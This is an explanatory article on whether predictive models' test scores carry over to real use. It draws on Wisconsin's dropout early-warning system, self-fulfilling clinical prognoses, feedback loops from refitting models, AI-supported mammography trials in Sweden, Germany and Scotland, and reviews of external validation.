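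The score ran from 0 to 100, with a margin of error that was usually about 3 points. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, students were labeled high risk if their score plus the margin was below 78.5, low risk if their score minus the margin was above 78.5, and moderate risk otherwise. About 11% of students were labeled high risk and 6% moderate risk.

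School counsellors mainly used the labels to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. The department recommended starting with the high-risk group but did not require it. About two-thirds of districts logged on in a given year.

### How accurate it was

Perdomo and colleagues checked the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders. Nearly 97% of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk students and just under 70% of the high-risk students. The AUC was 0.80.

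An earlier test of DEWS gave an AUC of 0.86. The lower score seems more likely to come from the gap in years between the fitting data and the test than from students becoming harder to predict. The models in use were fitted to much older year groups and had to predict later ones. When the researchers fitted a new model to a random four-fifths of these same students, using the same kinds of information, it scored 0.86 on the remaining fifth, with students from the same years in both the fitting data and the test.

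The scores also understated students' chances of graduating on time, and more so for White students. Around 80% of White students with a score of about 35 graduated on time. Non-White students with the same graduation rate had scores of about 60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore have put White students ahead of non-White students who were equally likely to drop out.

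### Estimating the effect of a label

High-risk students were more likely to drop out to begin with, so their lower graduation rate doesn't show whether the warnings helped. To get around this, Perdomo and colleagues used a method called regression discontinuity. A student whose score plus margin is 78.4 gets the high-risk label, and one at 78.6 gets the moderate label, although the two are almost equally likely to graduate. If the high-risk label brings effective help, the graduation rate should jump at the cut-off. The researchers fitted a straight line on each side of it:

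graduation = α + τH + γd + βHd

Here d is the distance from the cut-off, and H is 1 for students with the high-risk label and 0 for others. The effect of the label, τ, is the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. The analysis covered students within one point of the cut-off, in districts that used the system. Students just above and below the cut-off had similar attendance, backgrounds and schools, as the method requires.

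| Change of label | Students | Effect on on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

A 4.8-point gain would be large. If every high-risk student gained that much, about 340 more students would graduate on time in each year group of 65,000. But the interval includes zero, and the estimate fell to 2.4 points when the researchers included students up to two points from the cut-off. They would have needed nearly four times as many students near the cut-off to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of five points.

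So the study does not rule out that DEWS had an effect. It also measured only the effect of the label. A counsellor who looked at the scores would have treated students at 78.4 and 78.6 alike, and the department let schools choose their own threshold. Either way, DEWS could have helped students without causing a jump at 78.5.

A second test did not depend on the cut-off. If the warnings changed who graduated, a model given the DEWS predictions as well as the students' data should forecast graduation better than one given only the data. The AUC was 0.863 with the predictions and 0.862 without them. This is weak evidence against an effect, because the test relies on the predictions varying at random between similar students, and they varied only a little as the DEWS models changed from year to year.

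Randomized trials of other early-warning systems have had modest results. The largest that Perdomo and colleagues describe involved 73 schools in three Midwestern states. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in the schools with a warning system. Perdomo and colleagues report no effect on suspensions or low grade averages, but *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) says the same research also found a reduction in failed courses. One year was too short to measure graduation.

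### Why knowing the school was enough

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools needed individual scores. They fitted one model to everything known about each student and another only to data on the student's school and district, such as average test scores, spending and local incomes. Individual data raised the AUC by 0.082, from about 0.80 to 0.89, which most developers would consider substantial.

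Using the full model instead of the school-level model made much less difference to who would get help. Among the 11% of students rated most at risk, 61% of those chosen by the full model graduated on time, compared with 68% of those chosen by the school-level model. If help raised every student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, as long as there was room for it to rise, helping 1,000 students from either group would produce 50 more graduates. The number of graduates would rise from 610 to 660 in the first group and from 680 to 730 in the second.

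The school-level model did so well because Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated by income and race, and students at the same school tend to have similar chances of graduating. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Targeting whole schools also allows remedies that can't be given to one student alone, such as smaller classes.

The argument assumes that help is equally effective in both groups. If help instead prevented one dropout in eight, it would produce 49 more graduates per 1,000 students in the first group and 40 in the second, and the individual scores would be worth having. Perdomo and colleagues think the school-level group might respond better, because its students have higher attendance and test scores and so are closer to graduating. Nobody has measured how the effect differs between the groups. School-level targeting also overlooks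 struggling students at good schools, and the researchers warn against assuming it would work in a place like New York City.

### The state's response

The department, which had supplied the study's data, defended the system's purpose in a statement quoted in PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System*, saying that DEWS used the past to predict the future "all in order to change course in the present". After the news site The Markup published an investigation in April 2023, a spokesman said that the department was studying its early-warning systems and considering changes (García Mathewson, 2023, *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*). Some students had told The Markup that they found the labels stigmatizing.

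The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on October 12, 2023. Its letter to school districts did not mention the study and called the withdrawal a pause to explore tools that would "meet the current needs of school staff and the students they serve".

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the state never prescribed how schools should respond to a score and did not systematically record how they responded. It is therefore hard to say where the system fell short, if it did. The high-risk students may have received no additional help, or help that didn't work.

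### Who is at risk and who would benefit

A dropout model estimates a student's risk, but a school with limited places in a tutoring programme needs to know how much tutoring would change that risk:

benefit = P(graduates with help) − P(graduates without help)

Suppose a school can tutor 100 students. Each student in one group of 100 has a 40% chance of graduating, which tutoring would raise only to 42% because their main problems lie outside school. Each student in another group of 100 has a 75% chance, which tutoring would raise to 90%. If the school uses a model that ranks the students perfectly by risk and tutors those at highest risk, it will choose the first group and can expect 2 more graduates, instead of the 15 it could expect from tutoring the second.

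No test on stored records of outcomes can reveal this mistake by itself, because the records show how each student did either with help or without it, but not both. Estimating the benefit requires comparing similar people who did and did not get help, as in a randomized trial or an analysis of students near a cut-off. Such comparisons are rare in medicine too. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025), which adapts the cut-off method to clinical models whose formulas and thresholds change over time, notes that only a small fraction of publications on clinical risk models evaluate their effect on patients.

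### Forecasts that come true because people act on them

Acting on predictions also changes the outcomes used in later tests, much as subprime lending changed once lenders could sell loans based on a score. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves mathematically that this change in outcomes can make a harmful model look better.

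Their main example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital reserves it for patients with the longest predicted survival. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with faster-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it was helping.

The numbers in the table are invented. There are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and the outcome is six-month survival. Radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours but raises survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing ones.

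| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumour | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumour | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Share of survivors with a good forecast | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Share of deaths with a poor forecast | 60 of 100 (60%) | 80 of 120 (67%) |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

When a model gives only two different forecasts, AUC is the average of the two percentages above it. The new policy causes 20 more deaths within six months, and the AUC rises because the two groups now differ more.

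By contrast, AUC falls when a model directs an effective treatment to people at high risk. Suppose that 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack, and that a drug given to the high-risk group prevents 25 of the 40. The model's AUC then falls from 0.70 to 0.56. A hospital that monitored only AUC would keep the harmful radiotherapy policy and might drop the useful heart model.

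Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that one can interpret the change in AUC if one also knows whether the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and whether the model predicts a good outcome or a bad one. If the hospital used to treat everyone and now withholds treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, a higher AUC means harm. If it used to treat no one and now treats patients at high risk of a bad outcome, a lower AUC means benefit.

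A calibration check would reveal the change, because the radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed anyone's outcome. But the usual response to poor calibration is to refit the model. It would then correctly predict 20% survival, and the hospital would have even more reason to withhold the treatment.

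These results assume one two-valued feature, an earlier policy of treating either everyone or no one, and no change in the mix of patients. Real hospitals are more complicated, and a fall in AUC can also mean that a model works badly in a new place. The researchers suggest that their argument helps explain the poor results of the Epic sepsis model at Michigan. It probably explains little of them, because that validation excluded hospitalizations in which staff could receive the alerts.

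The paper does not report a hospital where a self-fulfilling forecast was shown to harm patients. But doctors sometimes treat people with a poor forecast less aggressively. In small cell lung cancer, for example, the Manchester score is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. In numerical experiments, harm also occurred together with a higher AUC when treatment effects were not extreme.

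### Models that degrade through their own use

Hospitals often refit a model when its performance declines, but refitting can undo the model's benefit if it has been preventing the outcome it predicts. Suppose 40 of 100 patients with certain signs would die, and an alert saves half of them. The new records show 20 deaths among 100 such patients. The refitted model therefore predicts a 20% risk, and if the alert threshold is 30%, the alerts stop and deaths return to 40. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) warned in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* of feedback loops between clinical models and the data on which hospitals later refit them.

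Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated such loops with the records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In one simulation, they divided intensive-care records into ten periods, fitted a model on the first to predict death, and simulated its use in the second. They changed the record from "died" to "survived" for a chosen share of the deaths the model correctly predicted, as if staff had acted and saved the patient. They then refitted the model and repeated the process, each time setting the threshold to catch 90% of deaths.

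Even when staff saved only 5% of the correctly flagged patients, one round of refitting reduced AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, so the share of survivors who were wrongly flagged rose from 56% to 73%. Over all rounds, specificity averaged 0.60 with no intervention, 0.48 when staff saved 5% and 0.41 when they saved 50%.

The first drop, from 0.82 to 0.74, does not isolate the effect of a model that works as intended, because the simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly left unflagged would die of neglect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die without the model. It catches 90 of them, and staff save 5% of those, or four or five patients. With a specificity of 0.44, it correctly leaves 396 patients unflagged, and about four of them die of neglect. At the lowest rate of intervention, neglect therefore changes about as many records as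 successful treatment does, and deaths among patients with low scores reduce AUC especially sharply. Vaid and colleagues write, however, that refitting can impair a model even without neglect.

Acting on one model's predictions can also affect another model. In a second simulation, staff used a model to prevent acute kidney injury, which also prevented some later deaths. The researchers then used the altered records to build a new model that predicted death. When staff prevented half of the correctly predicted kidney injuries, the new model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its PR AUC fell from 0.23 to 0.16.

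In a third simulation, two models made predictions for the same patients at once, and acting on one prediction could make the other out of date. When staff acted on 10% of correct warnings, they invalidated about 1% of the 23,053 predictions, and when they acted on 75%, they invalidated more than half.

Vaid and colleagues tried giving the model an input that marked the patients staff had acted on, and they also tried removing those patients from the data. After refitting, these corrections mostly restored PR AUC but not specificity. Both corrections require records of which predictions staff followed. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to start keeping such records promptly.

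### Measuring performance when clinicians respond

Testing a model only on untreated patients does not solve the problem, because clinicians choose whom to treat partly on the basis of the model's score, so the untreated patients are not typical. Suppose that in the heart-attack example clinicians treat 80 of the 100 high-risk patients and 10 of the 100 low-risk patients. Among the untreated, 8 of 20 high-risk patients and 9 of 90 low-risk patients have a heart attack. The model's sensitivity in this group is 8 / 17, or 47%, although it would have been 80% if nobody had received treatment.

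The rates within each risk group are still 40% and 10%, exactly as predicted. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, show that such conditional measures, which compare patients with the same characteristics, can remain valid when overall measures do not. (Performativity is their term for a prediction's influence on the outcome it predicts.)

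This works under either of two assumptions. The first is that treated and untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics would have had the same risk without treatment. This assumption fails if clinicians choose whom to treat using information that is not in the records. If they treat the sickest-looking patients in the high-risk group, perhaps only 5 of the 20 untreated patients will have a heart attack, and the model will wrongly seem to overestimate risk. The second assumption is that any such bias stays constant over time. The measured rate would then always be too low, but a change in it would still show that the model's performance had changed.

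Either assumption could fail in a hospital, since clinicians may come to trust a model more or less with experience. Feng and colleagues therefore tested their monitoring method in simulations with different levels of trust, then used it to detect a decline in a risk model's calibration during the COVID-19 pandemic.

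## Breast screening: a case where good test results were borne out

A randomized trial can measure a model's effect even when clinicians act on its predictions. Researchers in southern Sweden ran one to test software that reads mammograms. The software had done well on stored images. In the trial, radiologists who used it found more cancers with almost no additional false alarms.

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. A second reading finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, according to research cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. But more than 99 in 100 screened women have no cancer, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could pick out the mammograms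 that need a second reader.

### Results on stored mammograms

The software, Transpara, comes from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. It gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and the company set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score.

Lång and colleagues cite earlier tests of the same version on stored mammograms. In those tests, 87% to 90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening had a score of 10, as did 45% of interval cancers (those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening). *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* describes one of the test sets, which held 122,969 examinations from central Norway.

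The first result mainly shows that the software agreed with radiologists, while the second suggests that it could also detect cancers they had missed. But most women with a score of 10 are healthy, and stored images can't show how many of the missed cancers a radiologist would have recognized among the women with that score.

### How the trial worked

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or to reading with the software. Of the first 80,160 women who came for screening, only 127 opted out.

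In the software group, one radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists looked at the images without the marks first. The software flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women for more tests unless the flag was an obvious false alarm. A radiologist always made the final decision.

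More than nine in ten women in this group would have one reader instead of two, so cancers might be missed. The researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women, and could have stopped the trial if the software group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the standard group.

| Score | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
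|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Of the cancers found in the software group, 85% had a score of 10, close to the 87% to 90% in the earlier tests. The radiologists could see the scores, which may have led them to find more of the high-scoring cancers. But only 7% of examinations had a score of 10, below the intended 10%.

### Cancers, false alarms and workload

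The results for all the women come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and the final publication, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers.

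| | With software | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The detection rate was 29% higher with the software (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and the false-alarm rate was almost the same. Precision, the share of recalled women who had cancer, rose from 26% to 30%. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings. If they do 50 readings an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume, this would save about 970 hours, but nobody timed the readings.

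Sensitivity was 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5% with the software and 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

### Why interval cancers matter more than sensitivity on stored images

A woman with an interval cancer was told that her mammogram was normal and later learned she had cancer. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. The number of interval cancers also depends on what happens after the software scores the mammogram, including whether the radiologist notices the tumour and recalls the woman. Sensitivity measured on stored images does not account for these steps.

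The earlier tests imply that interval cancers would have fallen by 45% if radiologists had found every one with a score of 10. In the trial they fell by 12%, with a confidence interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Radiologists had good reason not to act on every high score. At the safety check, they had recalled 416 of the 2,875 women with a score of 10, and half of those recalled had cancer. Lång and colleagues also cite reviews in which only 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

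A better test result may not mean fewer interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one on stored Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1%. It gave the same score to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

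MASAI was designed mainly to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, and it narrowly did so, as the confidence interval's upper limit was an 18% increase. It did not show that the software reduces interval cancers. The difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), and the researchers acknowledge that the trial "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). A trial would need well over half a million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction.

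The software group also had fewer interval cancers of the more dangerous kinds. For example, it had 43 that were not luminal A, which is usually the least aggressive type, compared with 59 in the standard group. But a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in nine.

### Deaths and overdiagnosis

With the software, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next screening. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, so unless chance explains the difference, the other 65 are cancers that standard reading would have found later or that would never have caused symptoms. Finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms is called overdiagnosis, and it harms women by leading to unnecessary treatment.

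Overdiagnosis also raises measured sensitivity, because each harmless cancer detected counts as a true positive. Without the 65 additional cancers, sensitivity in the software group would be 273 / 355 = 77%, and the difference from standard reading would shrink from 6.7 percentage points to about 3.

The types of cancer found suggest that earlier detection explains much of the increase. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not grown into surrounding tissue. About half of these were high-grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade, which is the most likely to be harmless. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel interprets the results as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

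An older generation of detection software gives some reason for caution. Lång and colleagues cite a study in which the number of in situ cancers found rose by 34% after the software's introduction, with no similar rise in invasive cancers. The software also increased false alarms.

Later screening rounds could help to settle the question. If the software found cancers early, fewer should turn up in the same women next time, whereas overdiagnosis would leave later numbers unchanged. Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce such software, and the comparison will be harder if it is used to read the standard group's next mammograms.

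It is also unknown whether the software saves lives. Two years is too short to measure a difference in breast cancer deaths, and finding a tumour earlier prevents a death only if earlier treatment changes the patient's outcome.

### PRAIM: twelve German sites without randomization

MASAI used one make of mammography machine, and radiologists, most of them experienced, did all the readings at a single centre. The German PRAIM study covered much more varied conditions. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women screened at 12 sites, with 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers.

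The software was Vara MG, from the German company Vara. It tags the least suspicious examinations as normal. If a radiologist judges one of the most suspicious examinations to be normal, a "safety net" alerts them and shows where to look again. Two radiologists still read every examination.

The radiologists chose when to use the software, and some used it to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest. The standard group therefore had a larger share of suspicious examinations. Based on the published counts, this imbalance would have made the detection rate about 13% lower in the software group if the software had no effect.

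Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the examinations. They estimated each examination's chance of being read with the software, based on its tag and the pair or team of radiologists who read it, and gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group.

| Per 1,000 women | With software, raw | Standard, raw | With software, weighted | Standard, weighted |
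|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After weighting, the detection rate was 17.6% higher with the software (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was higher with the software before weighting and lower afterwards. The tags can't explain the higher rate before weighting, because the software group had more examinations tagged as normal and should have had fewer recalls. The radiologists who used the software most were probably those who recalled more women anyway.

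The study can show that the software worked in ordinary screening at many sites, but its estimate of the size of the effect is reliable only if the weighting captured everything that influenced the radiologists' choice of whether to use the software. Eisemann and colleagues checked this with a placebo analysis, where the true effect was zero. The estimate was 0.8%, which is reassuring, but its confidence interval runs from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could remain.

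The evidence from the safety net does not depend on comparing the groups. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 alerts, and 204 of the women involved had cancer. According to the study, these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but a second radiologist also read the images and would probably have caught some of them.

Overdiagnosis is a greater concern here than in MASAI. In situ cancers accounted for 0.6 of the one additional cancer found per 1,000 women, and the increase in invasive cancers could have been due to chance. The 2025 paper has no results on interval cancers.

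### A threshold that failed in Scotland

Good results on stored mammograms don't always carry over, even to another set of stored mammograms. Researchers in Aberdeen tested Mia, software from the British company Kheiron, on 55,916 examinations from routine screening in the Grampian region between 2016 and 2019. Mia's AUC was 0.95, but at the threshold Kheiron had set in advance, it would have recalled nearly half of the women, whereas the screening service had recalled 5%.

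Kheiron had not previously evaluated Mia on this model of mammography machine. It used some of the Scottish data to set a new threshold, which exposed a second problem. The machines' software had been upgraded during the period, at different times for different machines, and Mia's recall rate jumped after each upgrade. The monthly rate was 8% to 13% before the upgrades and 24% to 39% after them. Mia itself had not changed, and the upgrade did not make the first human reader less accurate.

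To fix this, Kheiron replaced the original threshold of 0.11 with 0.27 for images from before the upgrade and 0.43 for images from after it. The table compares the results on the 45,444 examinations that it had not used to set the thresholds.

| | Women recalled | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, original threshold | 48.3% | 98.3% | 52.1% |
| Mia, two local thresholds | 13.0% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
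| First human reader | 5.4% | 86.1% | 95.2% |

Sensitivity here covers only cancers found at screening. With the new thresholds, Mia would also have recalled 47 of 138 women who later had an interval cancer. Its recall rate was still more than twice the human reader's, so radiologists would need to sort out its false alarms. Many screening centres would also struggle to collect enough data to set their own thresholds.

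*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography software also needed a new threshold when 12 British sites ran it on current cases without letting it affect care. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found that 498 British machines varied in image-processing version, settings and X-ray dose, but it did not measure how much these differences affect any AI software.

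### What might explain the Swedish result

MASAI can't show why the software worked so well, because the trial compared only two ways of reading the same kind of mammogram. The Scottish and German results help narrow the possible explanations.

Screening programmes invite women of set ages at regular intervals, so their population is stable and prevalence changes little, unlike in the hospitals where COVID-19 set off a wave of sepsis alerts. If stability were essential, the software should help less when the mix of women changes. In PRAIM, radiologists recalled nearly four times as many women at a first screening as at later ones, yet the software was associated with similar increases in detection, 19% at first screenings and 18% at later ones, although the 19% figure is very uncertain.

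The task is also well defined. Every woman has the same standard views taken, and a biopsy confirms each cancer. Most of the women have no symptoms, so the images contain few signs that a doctor already suspected cancer, which a model could use as a shortcut. But the Scottish programme also had a stable population and the same task, so these two advantages can't be enough to make good test results hold up in deployment.

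Human readers may have kept the software's false alarms from reaching patients. Even among the examinations flagged as the riskiest 1% or so, they recalled only 39% of the women. They seem to have added less when the software rated the risk as low. In PRAIM's software group, only 20 of the 1,679 cancers were in examinations tagged as normal. A trial could test how much human reading of such examinations contributes by leaving them unread in one group, as long as it also counted interval cancers.

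Locally suitable thresholds are the best explanation for the contrast with Scotland. Vara set its thresholds on German screening data, aiming to tag 60% of examinations as normal, and in use it tagged 57%. In MASAI, the researchers used local scores to set the threshold for the extra flag but kept the company's scale for deciding who got a second reader.

A wrong threshold would also have done less damage in MASAI than in a system that recalls women by itself. If the software had given half of the women in Malmö a score of 10, radiologists would mainly have had more double reading to do. With too few scores of 10, more cancers would have depended on a single radiologist. Lång and colleagues plan to keep the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run newer software on them. Researchers could also use the mammograms to count the cancers that would move to single reading if the scores shifted,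 but they would need a new trial to find out how many of those the single reader would miss.

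## How often do test scores carry over?

Good test results held up in Swedish breast screening, but a few cases can't show how often that happens. Reviews of many models give a better idea. Most of these reviews cover medical imaging and rely on external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from a place or period not used to build it.

### Counts from radiology

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, looked for studies published between January 2015 and April 2021 that had tested a neural network on outside images as well as on its developers' own. They found 83 studies covering 86 models. Ridley, in *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, gives the changes in AUC as percentages, which correspond to these numbers:

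| Change in AUC on outside images | Models |
|---|---|
| Rose by 0.10 or more | 1 |
| Rose by 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 |
| Changed by less than 0.05 | 40 |
| Fell by 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 |
| Fell by 0.10 or more | 21 |

Of the 86 models, 70 (81%) scored lower on the outside data. The outside data sets were usually smaller, so chance must have moved many of the scores. Chance raises scores about as often as it lowers them, but 42 models lost 0.05 or more and only 4 gained that much. Most of these larger losses are therefore probably real.

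If AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.85, the share of pairs a model ranks wrongly rises from 10% to 15%. AUC fell by 0.116 in Indiana for the pneumonia network fitted on two hospitals, and by more than 0.2 for the COVID-19 networks, so these well-known failures are in the worst quarter. About half of the models in the review stayed within 0.05 of their original score or improved.

Yu and colleagues found no feature of the studies that explained which models' performance dropped most. According to Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, neither the size of the development data nor the number of hospitals that supplied it made a significant difference. But with only 86 models for many different diseases, the review could easily have missed a moderate effect. The largest gain came on a public collection of breast ultrasound images that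 contained very straightforward examples, so it is weak evidence of how the model would do on ordinary patients.

Newer reviews are smaller, and their results are mixed. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* covers six studies published from 2022 to 2025. A model that tells COVID-19 from influenza on CT scans fell from an AUC of 0.91 to 0.90 on outside data, and a commercial prostate MRI product fell from 0.95 to 0.91. A model that finds multiple sclerosis lesions scored 0.933 on outside scans when its training data included artificial images and 0.836 when it didn't. Six studies are too few to show that models have become more robust since the earlier review.

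Even for one disease, models can differ widely in how well their scores carry over. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-scan model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at another hospital, and two speech models whose AUCs fell from 0.98 to 0.78 and from 0.89 to around 0.8. Voices and recordings may vary more between places than brain scans do. In *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of models for an eye cancer, all three externally tested models roughly kept or improved their AUC. One model's AUC rose from 0.849 to 0.861, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated for the new patients, which AUC does not measure.

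Other reviews pool internal and external results separately. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* gives a pooled sensitivity of 89% in internal tests and 83% in external ones, with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.90. The internal figures come from 15 studies and the external ones from only 8, so the difference partly reflects different models. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* found that internal AUCs rose slightly between 2019 and 2026 while external AUCs gradually fell.

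### When the second test is harder

A lower score elsewhere may mean that the model has got worse, or that the new cases are harder for anyone. Ridley, in *Accuracy of AI algorithms may drop with independent data*, reports an experiment that helps separate the two. Researchers in Rhode Island took two kinds of neural network, DenseNet and the smaller MobileNetV2, and trained one of each on chest X-rays from the NIH archive and one of each on X-rays from Rhode Island Hospital, then tested all four networks on both collections.

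| Network and source of its training images | AUC, NIH | AUC, Rhode Island |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 0.900 | 0.924 |
| MobileNetV2, NIH | 0.893 | 0.917 |
| DenseNet, Rhode Island | 0.855 | 0.960 |
| MobileNetV2, Rhode Island | 0.847 | 0.951 |

Ridley writes that performance dropped by up to 5.2% on outside data, a figure that compares each network with the one trained at the test site. The Rhode Island DenseNet scored 0.105 lower on outside images than on images from its own site, a substantial loss by the standard of the radiology review, while the NIH DenseNet scored 0.024 higher. Every network did better on the Rhode Island images, so those must have been easier to classify. Comparing each network with a local one removes this difference and shows a moderate loss in both directions.

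*CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) tested eight chest X-ray models that different groups had developed with X-rays from Stanford and entered in a public competition. Rajpurkar and colleagues ran the models, unchanged, on 420 images from NIH, and compared them with radiologists on both the Stanford and NIH images. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

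| | Models, Stanford | Models, NIH | Radiologists, Stanford | Radiologists, NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five conditions | 0.570 | 0.578 | 0.568 | 0.537 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.643 | 0.517 | 0.566 | 0.492 |
| Consolidation (fluid or tissue filling the air spaces) | 0.336 | 0.551 | 0.359 | 0.455 |

None of the eight models was significantly worse than the radiologists on the NIH images, and five were significantly better. This is good evidence that X-ray models can hold up at a second institution. The models' average score stayed steady, but their scores on individual conditions changed a lot, falling by 0.126 on enlarged hearts and rising by 0.215 on consolidation. Radiologists' scores moved in the same directions, which suggests that much of the change came from the images or from how common each condition was. Radiology Business reports that an earlier review of imaging studies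 found that internal tests overestimate the accuracy of health professionals as well as models.

The same eight models all did significantly worse on smartphone photographs of X-rays, which a clinic without a digital connection might send for a second opinion. A physician photographed 668 X-rays displayed on a monitor, and the models' average coefficient fell by 0.036. Three models did significantly worse on the photographs than radiologists did on the originals.

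Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest that their models may have outperformed the earlier pneumonia networks because public datasets had become larger and better. But the test was retrospective, and 420 images may be too few to reveal failures in smaller groups of patients.

### Keeping a ranking and keeping a level

Test scores can rank models correctly yet poorly predict how well the chosen model will work. In the Rhode Island experiment, DenseNet beat MobileNetV2 on both collections when the two were trained on the same images, although their scores differed between collections.

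Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this on a much larger scale, with more than 3,000 models. They fitted many models to the same data, from simple logistic regressions to large neural networks, and measured each one's accuracy on held-back cases and on a shifted data set. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models often fell almost exactly on a line:

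Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If a is positive, a model that scores better on the original test also scores better on the new one. Scores stay the same only if a is 1 and b is 0, and in these experiments the line was usually lower than that. Suppose, for example, that a is 1 and b is −0.5.

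| | Original accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 87% |
| Model B | 90% | 78% |
| Model C | 80% | 63% |

Model A is the right choice of these models, but a buyer who requires at least 90% accuracy would have approved two of them, and neither is good enough in use.

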